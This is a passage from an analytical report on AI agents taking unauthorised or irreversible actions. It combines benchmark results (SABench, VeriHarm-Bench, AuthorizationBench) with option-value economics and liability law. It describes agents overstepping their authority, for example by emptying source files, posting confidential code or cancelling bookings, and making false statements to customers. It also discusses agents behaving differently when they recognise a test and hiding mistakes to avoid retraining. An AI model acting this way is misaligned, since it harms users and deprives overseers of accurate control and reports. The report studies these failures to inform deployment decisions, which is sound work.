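The last figure overstates how often agents succeed while doing harm. In 45 of the tasks, the request is deliberately ambiguous, such as an instruction to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice has sent two messages with that subject. The agent's instructions tell it to ask which one the user means. These tasks have no goal conditions, so every run counts as meeting the goal, and any change the agent makes before asking counts as a violation. They account for 192 of the 252 runs that combined success with a violation. On the other 156 tasks, which do have goal conditions, 60 of 1,477 successful runs (4.1%) contained an unauthorised change.

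The closest SABench comes to measuring irreversibility is a label for changes that people outside the workspace can see. About half of the runs with a violation (169 of 337) had at least one such change. Agents made an unauthorised change visible to outsiders in 2.0% of all runs on tasks with clear instructions and 27.3% of all runs on ambiguous tasks. Visibility is only a rough guide to whether a change can be undone. A wrongly sent email is hard to take back, but someone can correct a calendar invitation that went to a client, and an agent can permanently destroy a file that no outsider ever saw.

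For a firm choosing between agents, the differences among models may matter more than the average. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal almost equally often, in 87.6% and 88.1% of their runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

A firm that judges agents only by whether they meet the goal may also remove a useful precaution because it lowers the success rate. In a follow-up on 115 of the harder tasks, three models were told to stop and ask before making a change that outsiders could see or touching anything the user had not named. For GPT-5.4, the share of runs with violations fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, but the share that met the goal also fell, from 95.7% to 79.1%.

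Three people who had not designed the benchmark also judged 106 of the candidate changes, without knowing how the program had classified them. They reached no clear majority on 28, and their majority view matched the program's classification on 72 of the other 78. What a user has authorised is therefore often debatable, even in a small, tidy office, and a stricter or looser reading changes the violation rate.

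### Harmful success in coding

In *VERIHARM-BENCH*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to measure harmful success directly. They started with 200 coding tasks that ask for a shell script, a short program that manages files and system settings. An AI model slightly rewrote each request, leaving out a detail or giving the agent more discretion, but never asking for anything harmful. It also wrote a test for one particular harm. An agent then attempted the rewritten task without seeing the tests. If the agent did the task correctly but also caused the harm, Chen and colleagues kept the task as a candidate. Otherwise, the rewriting model could try again up to four more times, using what had happened in earlier attempts.

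For example, in one task an agent must write a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines. The rewritten version adds the requirement that running the script again should not append the same text twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the source file after copying its contents. The merged file was correct, but the user had not asked the agent to change the source file.

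This search produced 1,046 candidates, and AI judges helped choose the best 150. Four newer models, none of which had taken part in building the benchmark, then attempted them:

| Model | Task done correctly | Done correctly, with the harm | Done correctly, without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
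| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

Every task in the benchmark had already led another agent to do harm, so the 58.2% is not a rate for everyday coding. It does show that stronger models often make the same mistakes as the weaker ones used in the search. The search results give a better idea of how easily harm arises. The first rewording produced a harmful success in 16.1% of cases with one rewriting model and 21.1% with the other. Within five attempts, the figures rose to 64.1% and 70.6%. Real users don't try to write requests that lead agents to do harm, but many leave out details.

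Chen and colleagues sort the harms into overlapping types but don't score how severe or reversible each harm is. About 51% of the tasks involve deleting or emptying files, 34% corrupting data in place, and 23% loosening permissions, for instance by letting every user on a computer edit a file. Even a deletion may do little lasting harm. In the example of the merged files, most of the lost text survives in the other file.

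The harm test examines only the state of the computer at the end of the run. If an agent opens a confidential folder to everyone and closes it again before finishing, the test doesn't detect the exposure. In the Meta incident, access was similarly open for two hours and then closed. Each task also tests for a single harm, so the benchmark misses any others that occur. Some of the recorded harms are also doubtful. Three people checked a sample of 25 of the 150 tasks and by majority vote accepted 84% as valid, meaning that the request was realistic, the harm was unintended and the test worked properly.

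### Acting beyond what the user authorised

An agent can exceed its authority without doing any damage, for example by deleting promotional emails that its user only wanted it to list. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built AuthorizationBench to measure unauthorised actions separately from harm. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's request, what counts as completing it, and one or more actions that the user has not authorised. The software doesn't block those actions, so the agent itself has to avoid them.

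In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult an online forum. The agent exposes the user's confidential code by posting it there, then completes the task by reporting the correct fix.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models at low and high reasoning effort in three software frameworks, running 6,864 trials in total. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of all runs and in 19.1% of the 6,327 runs that completed the task. Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework, completion rates did not correlate with how often agents exceeded their authorisation. Overall, they did so about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%).

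They also compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorised action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause such harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. Only one of the four models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was clearly more careful when harm was at stake. This gives a principal little reason to expect that an agent will take more care over serious steps on its own initiative.

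In about 12% of all runs, an agent took an unauthorised action that caused direct harm inside the simulation. These runs make up 63.4% of those in which an agent overstepped. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much of that harm was irreversible.

In 87 further pairs, agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. That difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, effort and type of task, but it does not prove that asking prevents overstepping, because agents may ask more often on tasks where the limits are easier to see.

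### When a broken rule does no lasting harm

The highest rates come from studies that count any breach of procedure. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. τ-bench scores final results, such as whether the right booking is in the database. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 read transcripts from three models and check whether each agent had followed company policy, reported data accurately and answered the customer's questions. They found breaches in 27–78% of the runs that τ-bench had scored as successes.

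Many of these breaches are false statements, and the study does not separate those that caused lasting harm. Telling a customer the wrong luggage allowance does no harm if the customer travels with a small bag, but a false statement about refunds can be expensive, as one from Air Canada's chatbot was for the airline. GPT-5 also graded its own runs along with those of the other two models. Cao and colleagues found flaws in τ-bench, including tasks that did not allow for legitimate solutions.

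A breach of an agent's instructions can be mild. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a program that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses AI judges to check whether the agent followed them. AgentPex analysed 424 runs on a later version of the same benchmark. In one, a customer asked an airline agent to sort out duplicate bookings and chose two to cancel, and the agent cancelled them. The benchmark gave the run a perfect score, but AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100, partly because the agent broke a rule against subjective comments by remarking that the new itinerary "now makes more sense".

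The agent also failed to check that the cancellations had gone through. This failure matters more, because a customer who wrongly believes a flight is cancelled may miss the refund deadline. In this run both cancellations had worked, so skipping the check did no harm.

| Study | What counts against the agent | Share of successful runs | Where the tasks came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABench | Any unauthorised change | 12.8%, or 4.1% without the ambiguous tasks | Office tasks written to contain a trap |
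| VeriHarm-Bench | One specified harm | 61.1% | Coding tasks on which another agent had done harm |
| AuthorizationBench | A specified unauthorised action | 19.1% | Known cases of overstepping, and variations on them |
| Cao and colleagues | Any of six kinds of procedural breach | 27–78% | An existing customer service benchmark |

### From simulated offices to real ones

None of these percentages measures how often a particular firm's agent will do lasting harm. The first three benchmarks consist of tasks in which something can easily go wrong, whereas most of a purchasing agent's work is probably routine. If one order in 50 involves a trap like those in SABench, and the agent falls into 4.1% of them, it makes an unauthorised change in fewer than one order in 1,000. To estimate its own rate, the firm would need to know how common such traps are in its own work, which it cannot learn from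 a benchmark.

The rates of harm recorded on real systems also differ enormously. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three serious break-ins, or one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a capture-the-flag exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards against hacking that come with Anthropic's general-release models were off. Both searches looked for actions beyond the intended test, but they may have used different thresholds for seriousness. Even allowing for that, the setting evidently makes a very large difference.

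Comparisons between models on one benchmark carry over to real use better than the rates of harm it measures. In SABench, one model made three times as many unauthorised changes as another with the same completion rate, and this finding does not depend on how often traps occur in real offices. SABench also recounted violations under three looser definitions of what the user had authorised, and the ranking of models stayed much the same.

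Simulations leave out most of what happens after an agent acts. At Meta, an employee exposed data by acting on an agent's wrong answer, and in Philadelphia, a spam filter caught an agent's false tip before it wasted anyone's time. A simulated office has no such employee or filter, so it can understate or overstate the harm. AuthorizationBench includes a simulated user, but that user is always available and refuses every unauthorised action the agent proposes. A real manager may be unavailable, or may get so many requests that they approve some without reading them.

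An agent may also behave differently if it mistakes a real system for a simulation. The models in Anthropic's security incidents had instructions that described a simulation, which may have made them less careful than they would be in a real office. If so, tests that agents recognise as tests could exaggerate how much harm agents do. Such tests could also understate the harm if agents behave better than usual when they recognise a safety test.

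Automated graders are accurate enough to measure common failures, but their errors can greatly distort estimates of rare ones. A human who checked 100 runs from AuthorizationBench agreed with the AI judge on 97, and an error of that size matters little when the failure rate is about 19%. But if one run in 1,000 causes irreversible harm, and a grader finds all of these but also wrongly flags 3% of the other runs, then in 10,000 runs it would flag ten real cases and about 300 false ones. The rate of irreversible harm calculated from that total would be about 31 times the true rate.

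Measuring rare harms also takes far more runs than these benchmarks have tasks. If a model completes 201 independent tasks without an irreversible mistake, a firm can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.5%. For a purchasing agent that makes 80 irreversible calls a month, or 960 a year, a rate of 1.5% per call would mean about 14 mistakes a year. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the firm would need about 3,000 independent runs without a mistake, on tasks that resemble its own.

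A firm deciding whether to replace a human buyer would also want to know how often people make such mistakes. The TV4 case shows that people can make them on a similar scale to the PocketOS deletion. The SABench study gave three people 29 of its tasks, in a simplified form that let them choose actions from a menu or ask first. They mostly asked first on the ambiguous tasks. Three people are too few to compare with the models, and the study does not attempt the comparison.

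## What is it worth to wait before an irreversible step?

A firm would need thousands of runs to measure how often its agent makes an irreversible mistake. It can often learn more about a single step, because a check beforehand may reveal whether that step is a mistake. But checking takes time, and the step may be worth less afterwards. Economists worked out when such a delay is worthwhile, first for decisions about land and later for business investment.

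### Why a positive expected value is not enough

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates it in a simple form. Someone has to choose whether to develop a tract of land now, in a second period, or never, and development can't be undone. Nobody yet knows what the land will be worth developed or preserved, but they will by the second period. A conventional cost-benefit analysis replaces the unknown benefits with their expected values and picks the larger total. This leaves out the option of preserving the land for now and deciding once its value is known.

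Someone who must decide today can only pick the option that is best on average. Someone who waits can pick whichever option turns out to be best, and the average of those best outcomes is at least as high:

E[max(D, P)] ≥ max(E[D], E[P])

Here D and P are the second-period benefits of developing and preserving. Only someone who has not yet developed the land can use this advantage, because a developer has no choice left. Developing can therefore have a positive expected value and still be the wrong decision today, even for someone who is indifferent to risk. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) points out that most investment spending is largely irreversible and can be delayed, so the argument extends well beyond land.

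### Four values for one contract

Suppose the purchasing agent can sign a supply contract today. There is an 80% chance that the supplier is sound, in which case the firm gains $100,000. Otherwise, it loses $300,000. The expected value of signing today is $80,000 − $60,000 = $20,000. A week-long audit would reveal whether the supplier is sound, but waiting for it would reduce the possible gain to $90,000 and leave the possible loss at $300,000. These figures are illustrative and exclude the cost of the audit.

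Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, provides a two-period model that fits this case. A decision-maker can act in the first period, which is irreversible, or hold off and choose in the second, by which time the uncertainty has gone. V(1) is the value of acting now. The value of holding off depends on what the decision-maker expects to be able to do later:

- Vₙ(0) is the value if the choice is now or never. For the contract it is $0.
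- Vₚ(0) is the value if the firm can postpone but expects to learn nothing. It would sign next week on today's odds, which is worth 80% of $90,000 minus 20% of $300,000, or $12,000.
- Vₗ(0) is the value if the firm can postpone and will learn. It signs only with a sound supplier, which is worth 80% of $90,000, or $72,000.

Traeger builds four quantities from these values. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is named after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who treated an investment opportunity like a financial option, which is a right, but not an obligation, to buy something later.

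| Quantity | Formula | What it measures | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net present value | V(1) − Vₙ(0) | The gain from acting now instead of never | $20,000 |
| Quasi-option value | Vₗ(0) − Vₚ(0) | The gain from learning, if the firm postpones | $60,000 |
| Simple option value | Vₚ(0) − Vₙ(0) | The gain from being able to act later, without learning | $12,000 |
| Dixit–Pindyck option value | max{V(1), Vₗ(0)} − max{V(1), Vₙ(0)} | The gain from being able to postpone and learn, over the best now-or-never choice | $52,000 |

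Under Traeger's rule, the firm adds the quasi-option and simple option values together and signs today only if the net present value is higher than their total. The net present value is $20,000 and the total is $72,000, so the firm should wait. The Dixit–Pindyck value, $52,000, leads to the same decision, because the firm should wait whenever that value is above zero. It is also the most the firm should pay for a week's extension if the supplier insists on an answer today.

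Fisher argued that the quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck value are equivalent. Traeger shows that they coincide only in special cases, for instance when acting now has a net present value of zero and postponing without learning would also be worth nothing. Changing one assumption at a time in the contract example shows how far apart they can be:

| Assumption | Net present value | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Dixit–Pindyck value | Better choice |
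|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $20,000 | $60,000 | $12,000 | $52,000 | Wait |
| Supplier 95% likely to be sound | $80,000 | $15,000 | $70,500 | $5,500 | Wait |
| Supplier 99% likely to be sound | $96,000 | $3,000 | $86,100 | $0 | Sign |
| Delay cuts the gain to $20,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 | $0 | $0 | Sign |

With a 95% chance of a sound supplier, the quasi-option value is far below the net present value, yet waiting is still better because the firm gives up only the part of the $80,000 that the delay destroys. The simple option value accounts for the rest. In the last row, the quasi-option value is positive even though the firm should sign at once. Learning would be worth $16,000 to a firm that had already decided to wait, but signing today is worth more than waiting.

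A firm that looks only at expected value will sign whenever it thinks the supplier is more than 75% likely to be sound. If it also considers the option of an audit, it should sign without one only when it is about 97% sure.

OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* warns analysts not to add quasi-option value to the other benefits as if it were a separate one, which is an easy mistake. It quotes the economist Myrick Freeman and colleagues, who say that the value comes from using a better decision procedure and that someone who already uses that procedure has no reason to calculate it. The purchasing firm could skip all four quantities and compare $20,000 for signing now with $72,000 for waiting.

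### How results reward the agent that skips the audit

Suppose two agents face identical contracts and only one waits for the audit. In four cases out of five the supplier is sound, and the agent that skipped the audit gains $100,000 while the one that waited gains $90,000. A manager who compares their gains after a single contract will therefore prefer the worse agent 80% of the time.

If five contracts match the odds exactly, the hasty agent earns $100,000 in total and the careful one $360,000. But a firm that signs four such contracts a year has a 41% chance of meeting no unsound supplier that year, in which case the hasty agent finishes $40,000 ahead. The hasty agent needs 30 sound contracts to build a lead that covers its loss on one unsound supplier. If an unsound supplier takes two years to fail, the hasty agent will have better quarterly figures until then.

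The careful agent's best work also doesn't show in its results. When the audit exposes an unsound supplier, the agent doesn't sign and reports a gain of zero after a week's delay. The $300,000 it saved doesn't appear in the firm's accounts. To see that the agent decided well, the manager would have to inspect its steps to learn what it knew at the time and what it could still have found out.

An agent designed to maximise expected value, as Traeger's rule does, will choose "audit first, then decide" if that is among its options. *Metis AI* (2026), which applies Arrow and Fisher's argument to AI systems in general, is therefore too sweeping in claiming that systems designed this way commit to irreversible steps too early because they treat each decision as a one-off calculation. The danger is real when the task leaves out the option to audit first. If a manager tells the agent to sign a supplier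 by Friday and scores it on whether it has signed, waiting counts as failure. In the SABench office tasks, telling GPT-5.4 to ask first likewise lowered its success rate.

### The bad news principle

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, used the same reasoning in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) to explain why business investment rises and falls so sharply. He showed that an investor should commit now only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that new information will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. For the supply contract, the expected cost of delay is 80% of $10,000, or $8,000, and the expected loss from a mistake is 20% of $300,000, or $60,000. Waiting is therefore better by $52,000, which matches the Dixit–Pindyck value.

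The possible gain doesn't appear in this rule. Bernanke called this the "bad news principle" in the version published in 1983, and Maoz (2004) explains the reason for it in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*. If the news is good, the investor collects the later profits whether they committed early or waited, so those profits cancel out of the comparison and leave only the difference that delay makes in the meantime.

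Suppose a sound supplier would bring the firm $1 million and a week's delay still costs $10,000. The expected value of signing today rises from $20,000 to $740,000, but waiting is still better by the same $52,000. If instead the original contract's possible loss falls to $30,000, signing today is worth $74,000 and waiting is worth $72,000, so the firm should sign at once. Bernanke concludes that present value is an unreliable guide to irreversible commitments, since a project may be worth deferring however large its present value.

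The principle depends on how delay affects the gain. In Bernanke's model, waiting adds the same amount to the project's cost however well the project turns out. If a week's delay instead destroyed a tenth of the $1 million, its expected cost would be $80,000, more than the $60,000 expected loss from a mistake, and the firm should sign without waiting. A large gain is therefore a reason to hurry only to the extent that delay reduces it. This makes a reviewer's task easier, because although an agent proposing a contract will probably begin with how much it could earn, the reviewer mainly needs to know how likely the contract is to be a mistake, how bad that would be and what a delay would cost.

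A step can be a mistake in this sense even if it makes a profit. Bernanke imagines an economy that imports energy, just after the exporters form a cartel that may or may not last. Firms can invest in energy-intensive or energy-saving machines. Both kinds earn money whatever happens, and idle funds earn nothing. Firms may still prefer to leave their funds idle for a while, because they can't convert the machines if they turn out to have bought the wrong kind once the cartel's future becomes clear. Bernanke adds that investment would probably stop altogether if the returns on energy-intensive machines were multiplied by 1,000 without a cartel and by ten with one, and the returns on energy-saving machines by 100. Every machine would earn more, but firms that chose the wrong kind would forgo far more money. A purchasing agent faces a similar choice between two profitable exclusive contracts,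 because signing one rules out the other.

### When waiting gains nothing

Waiting helps only if the firm learns something that matters to the decision. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing where it cannot resolve the uncertainty. If the supplier's survival depends on a court ruling two years away, a week's pause leaves the odds at 80%. The delayed contract is then worth $12,000, less than the $20,000 from signing today. An audit that is sometimes wrong falls between these cases. Calling for review of every uncertain step is a poor policy because some uncertainties will be just as great after the review.

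The firm must also be able to use what it learns. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, note that even good information has no economic value if the person who receives it isn't free to change course. Suppose the agent orders the audit, but a production deadline forces it to sign regardless of what the auditors find. The firm again gets $12,000, which is $8,000 less than if it had signed immediately. The same problem arises when a reviewer can comment on a contract but can't stop it.

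The delay must also leave enough of the gain to make waiting worthwhile. In the supply contract, waiting is better than signing today as long as a sound supplier is still worth more than $25,000 after the delay, so the firm could lose up to three quarters of the gain. It can accept so large a loss only because signing is irreversible. If the firm could leave an unsound supplier at no cost, signing today would be worth $80,000, which is $8,000 more than waiting. The two choices are worth the same when an unsound supplier would lose the firm $40,000. If an exit clause kept the loss below that amount, the firm could sign first and find out about the supplier afterwards.

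Sometimes a firm can learn only by acting. Documents may not show whether a supplier delivers on time, for example, so waiting would reveal nothing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models this problem for companies adopting AI, which can deploy a system fully, wait for better ones or run a limited pilot. Waiting preserves the option to deploy later but doesn't show the company how the technology would work in its own organisation. A pilot does show this, costs a limited amount and leaves the main decision open. The purchasing agent could similarly place a trial order. If the trial cost the firm $5,000 and revealed as much as the audit in the same week, it would still be worth $67,000.

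A trial is an option in the economists' sense only if it meets certain conditions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites earlier work by Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal in which an option needs a credible right to act later, a limited possible loss and a genuine decision at the end. A trial order that always leads to a full contract fails the last condition and is just the first instalment of an irreversible purchase.

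### Can the prospect of learning justify doing more now?

Arrow and Fisher's argument suggests that the more someone expects to learn, the less they should commit today. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, tested this by asking how a first decision should change if better information will arrive before the second. The suggestion is correct for an all-or-nothing irreversible step, because better information can't help someone who has already taken the step and so can only raise the value of waiting. It is also correct for a planner who can turn any share of a piece of farmland into highway. The planner should pave less of it when more information is coming.

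The effect can reverse when the first decision is a matter of degree. Epstein considers a person who divides their wealth between spending and saving and will later learn more about the return on savings. Spending is irreversible, which is a reason to save more until the information arrives. But the information also lets the person use their savings better, so they can afford to spend more today. Which effect is stronger depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to someone as they get richer. Below 1 the person should save more, above 1 they should save less, and at exactly 1 the prospect of learning makes no difference.

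Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a firm that must order machines now but can hire workers later, when it knows more about the price of its product. If the firm expects to learn more, it should order fewer machines when workers can easily replace them and more when they can't.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) defend the original argument in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. They reply that ordering more machines can be the flexible choice, because a firm that can't substitute workers for machines needs plenty of machines to raise output later. They accept that saving less is a true exception but regard it as a special case, which arises when people strongly prefer steady spending over time. Their simulations suggest that this preference causes the reversal and that risk aversion alone does not.

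The reply is convincing about the machines, but it makes the principle harder to apply. A firm must first work out which choice keeps its options open, and this may not be the smaller one. If the purchasing agent has to order packing machines before the Christmas season and can hire temporary staff once demand is clear, an extra machine may be the cautious order. A rule that sends every large order for review and lets small ones through would miss the risk of ordering too little. For a contract that the agent either signs or doesn't, the simpler result holds, and the chance to learn more can only favour waiting.

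### When waiting is irreversible too

In the contract example, the supplier keeps the offer open. If it might instead withdraw the offer for good during the audit, waiting is worth $72,000 multiplied by the chance that the offer survives, which beats signing today unless that chance is below about 28%. An expiring offer is therefore a weaker reason to hurry than it may seem, at least when a bad deal costs much more than a good one earns. If the possible loss were $50,000, signing today would be worth $70,000, and even a 3% risk of losing the offer would make the audit a mistake.

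Fisher and Hanemann studied cases in which doing nothing causes the irreversible harm. Nutrients from fertiliser and sewage may cause a less desirable fish to replace the trout in a lake, and the trout may not return even after the water is clean again. Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if someone who doesn't control the pollution during that period expects that controlling it later will never be worthwhile, whatever they learn. The prospect of learning is usually an argument for waiting, but in a critical period it strengthens the case for controlling pollution at once. Doing so keeps both options open, because pollution can resume if the controls prove unnecessary. When the irreversible damage begins only after a further delay, or is temporary, the prospect of learning can favour either acting now or waiting.

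Suppose an agent faces the same situation in a firm's payment system, where it notices signs that someone has tampered with a file of outgoing payments. There is a 10% chance that the file is false and $500,000 will go to thieves who can't be traced, so letting the payments go has an expected cost of $50,000. Cancelling them all would cost $100,000 in penalties, so if those were the only choices, the agent should let the payments go. But it can also pause them for a day at a cost of $20,000 while staff check the file, and cancel them only if the file is false. The expected cost is then $20,000 plus 10% of $100,000, or $30,000. The check helps only if the agent pauses the payments immediately. If a rule made it wait for approval before changing anything in the payment system, the money would leave before anyone replied.

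Some decisions are irreversible either way. The OECD chapter gives climate policy as an example, since a country can't recover what it spends on cutting emissions and can't quickly undo the warming if it delays. An exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares the information gained by waiting with a penalty for irreversible damage in the meantime. Waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast-approaching tipping points favour early action. A software company that finds a security flaw has a similar problem. It can't take back a public warning, which also informs attackers, but if it warns customers too late, they can't make stolen data secret again. How long it should investigate first depends on whether its engineers are likely to understand the flaw before attackers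 find it.

### How large is the effect in practice?

Few studies have measured quasi-option value. *Forest Conservation in Costa Rica* (Bulte, van Soest and colleagues, 2002) calculates how much primary forest the country should keep when the future benefits of conservation are uncertain but rising. It finds that uncertainty justifies keeping more forest, and calls the effect on the incentive to conserve "substantial". Two ordinary valuation questions mattered more: how fast the benefits would grow, and whether other countries would pay for the benefits they received. Without such payments, the study found, further deforestation might be justified. The OECD chapter describes quasi-option value as considerably less important than these questions, and mentions an earlier study with a consistent result.

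Other evidence suggests a larger effect. The OECD chapter also describes a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. It estimated how much compensation people would want for committing to the improvements immediately instead of taking a year to learn more. The amount was more than 75% of what they would pay on average for the options to improve the lake. The sample was small, and people might choose differently with real money. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* examines real decisions by Canadian copper mines to add capacity. Option theory explained the size and timing of these investments well, while a test rejected the rule of investing whenever net present value is positive. This is evidence that firms consider the value of waiting, but not that this value is large in other industries.

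The supply contract was an easy case for waiting, since a single week removed all the uncertainty at little cost. The decision is much harder for forests, because people learn their value over decades. Even for the contract, the decision depends on an ordinary estimate of the loss. If the $300,000 loss should have been $35,000, the firm would do better to sign today, and it could not find the error by refining the option formulas. For a step such as releasing customers' data, the most important figure may be a loss to outsiders that the firm has never tried to estimate.

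## Why not let the agent act and impose penalties afterwards?

The best argument for judging by results is that a firm has a much stronger reason to estimate outsiders' losses if it will have to pay for them. This holds even when the harm is irreversible. Nobody can make leaked medical records secret again, but the prospect of a penalty can prevent a leak by giving those who would pay it a reason to take care. States punish murder partly for this reason, even though punishment cannot bring back the victim.

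Suppose a company uses an AI agent to bill patients for medical clinics. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent sends patients' records to the wrong people and causes $50 million of harm, so the expected harm is $500,000 a year. Requiring staff to approve every transfer of records would cost $100,000 a year and reduce the chance to 0.2%, which would lower the expected harm to $100,000 a year. These figures are illustrative.

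In *Liability for Accidents*, the economist Steven Shavell (2008) writes the total cost of a risk as x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm. For the billing company, the total is $500,000 a year without prior approvals and $200,000 with them. Under strict liability, injurers pay for all the harm they cause, even if they were careful. Their own expected costs then equal the total, so they choose the level of care that minimizes it. The billing company would therefore choose to introduce prior approvals and stop judging its agent only by results, even if a court judged the company that way.

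### Liability or safety rules?

A state can also require precautions and check them before anyone gets hurt. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which approach works better: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well when the people who might cause harm know more about the risk than officials do. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of an exposed live wire. Officials who don't know how likely anyone is to step on it will struggle to set a sensible rule, but they can make the owner pay if someone does. But if only the officials know that an insecticide causes cancer, they should restrict it or warn people, since users won't guard against a danger they don't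 know about.

Victims must also be able to find the injurer and collect. If only a share q of injurers pay, a court can in principle restore the incentive by multiplying damages by 1/q. If victims could trace only one leak in four, the billing company should pay $200 million for a $50 million leak. But higher damages make it more likely that an injurer can't pay.

Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits have at least a dollar of administrative costs for every dollar a victim receives. But lawsuits arise only after harm, and most dangerous behaviour harms nobody. Shavell roughly estimates that a system dealing with all dangerous behaviour would have at least a thousand times as many cases. Putting a police officer in every car would prevent a lot of bad driving at absurd expense, and approving every tool call an agent makes would be similarly wasteful.

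Shavell concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct rules. Such rules work best for precautions that are easy to judge and check. An inspector can see whether a hotel has sprinklers, but can't easily say how much wood it may safely store in the basement. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about the risk and some injurers never pay in full.

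### When the injurer cannot pay

An injurer is judgment-proof if they can't pay the full damages a court awards. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who treats an accident that causes $100,000 of liability exactly like one that causes $30,000, because either would take everything they own.

If the billing company has only $1 million, it will treat the $50 million leak as a $1 million loss. Its expected penalty is then $10,000 a year without approvals and $2,000 with them. The approvals would save the company $8,000 and cost it $100,000, so it skips them, even though they would prevent $400,000 of expected harm a year. The company may also take on work that it should refuse, since it bears only a fiftieth of the risk.

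The company can have an adequate incentive with less than the full $50 million at stake. Approvals reduce the chance of a leak by 0.8 percentage points, so they are worth at least $100,000 a year to any company with at least $12.5 million to lose. The threshold is lower under the negligence rule, which makes injurers pay only if they took less care than the law requires. If a court regards approvals as the required care, a company that uses them owes nothing for a leak, so having $10 million at stake is enough to make them worthwhile.

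A penalty for the risky act itself works on much poorer companies. If the company with $1 million were certain to be fined $100,000 a year for running the agent without approvals, that would persuade it to require them. If inspectors came only one year in five, the fine would have to be about $500,000, which the company could still pay. Shavell explains that such fines can be much smaller than damages because they don't depend on harm occurring. But they require someone to inspect how the company works, so using them is no longer judging by results.

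### Penalising the agent

A court can't fine an AI agent. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm, treats AI systems as objects that can't bear legal responsibility. The agent also owns nothing, so a $50 million judgment would deter it no more than a $1 judgment.

The firm or the developer can retrain or replace an agent after it makes a mistake, but this prevents a first irreversible mistake only if training has already shaped what the agent does in rare cases. Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once in 100,000 runs. A developer who trains the agent on 10,000 ordinary runs has only about a 10% chance of including it. Developers can construct such situations deliberately and penalise bad choices in a simulation, where mistakes do no real harm. But the agent must then apply that training to a real case that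 looks different. The AuthorizationBench results are discouraging, because most of the models were not clearly more careful when harm was at stake.

An agent that could anticipate retraining and wanted to avoid it might respond to the threat as a person would. But it would also have a reason to hide its mistakes as well as avoid them, because undetected mistakes would not be penalized.

Knowledge is the agent's one advantage on Shavell's list. It has just read the emails and contract drafts that bear on its next step, which a manager would still have to read. Replacing the agent also costs much less than a lawsuit. These are good reasons to let it make routine decisions and correct it later, but it still has nothing to lose from a penalty.

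Some legal scholars would change that by having AI agents operate through limited-liability entities, which *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls "A-corps". These would make it possible to identify the people behind an agent, and to hold the AI itself accountable where people can't fully control it. Victims could more easily find someone to sue. But the proposal would deter harm only if the AI system acts to protect the entity's assets, and an A-corp with $1 million would be as judgment-proof as the billing company. The paper points out that existing law can sometimes make the owners of such entities pay, and is open to unlimited liability if experience shows it is necessary.

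### Penalising the firm that uses the agent

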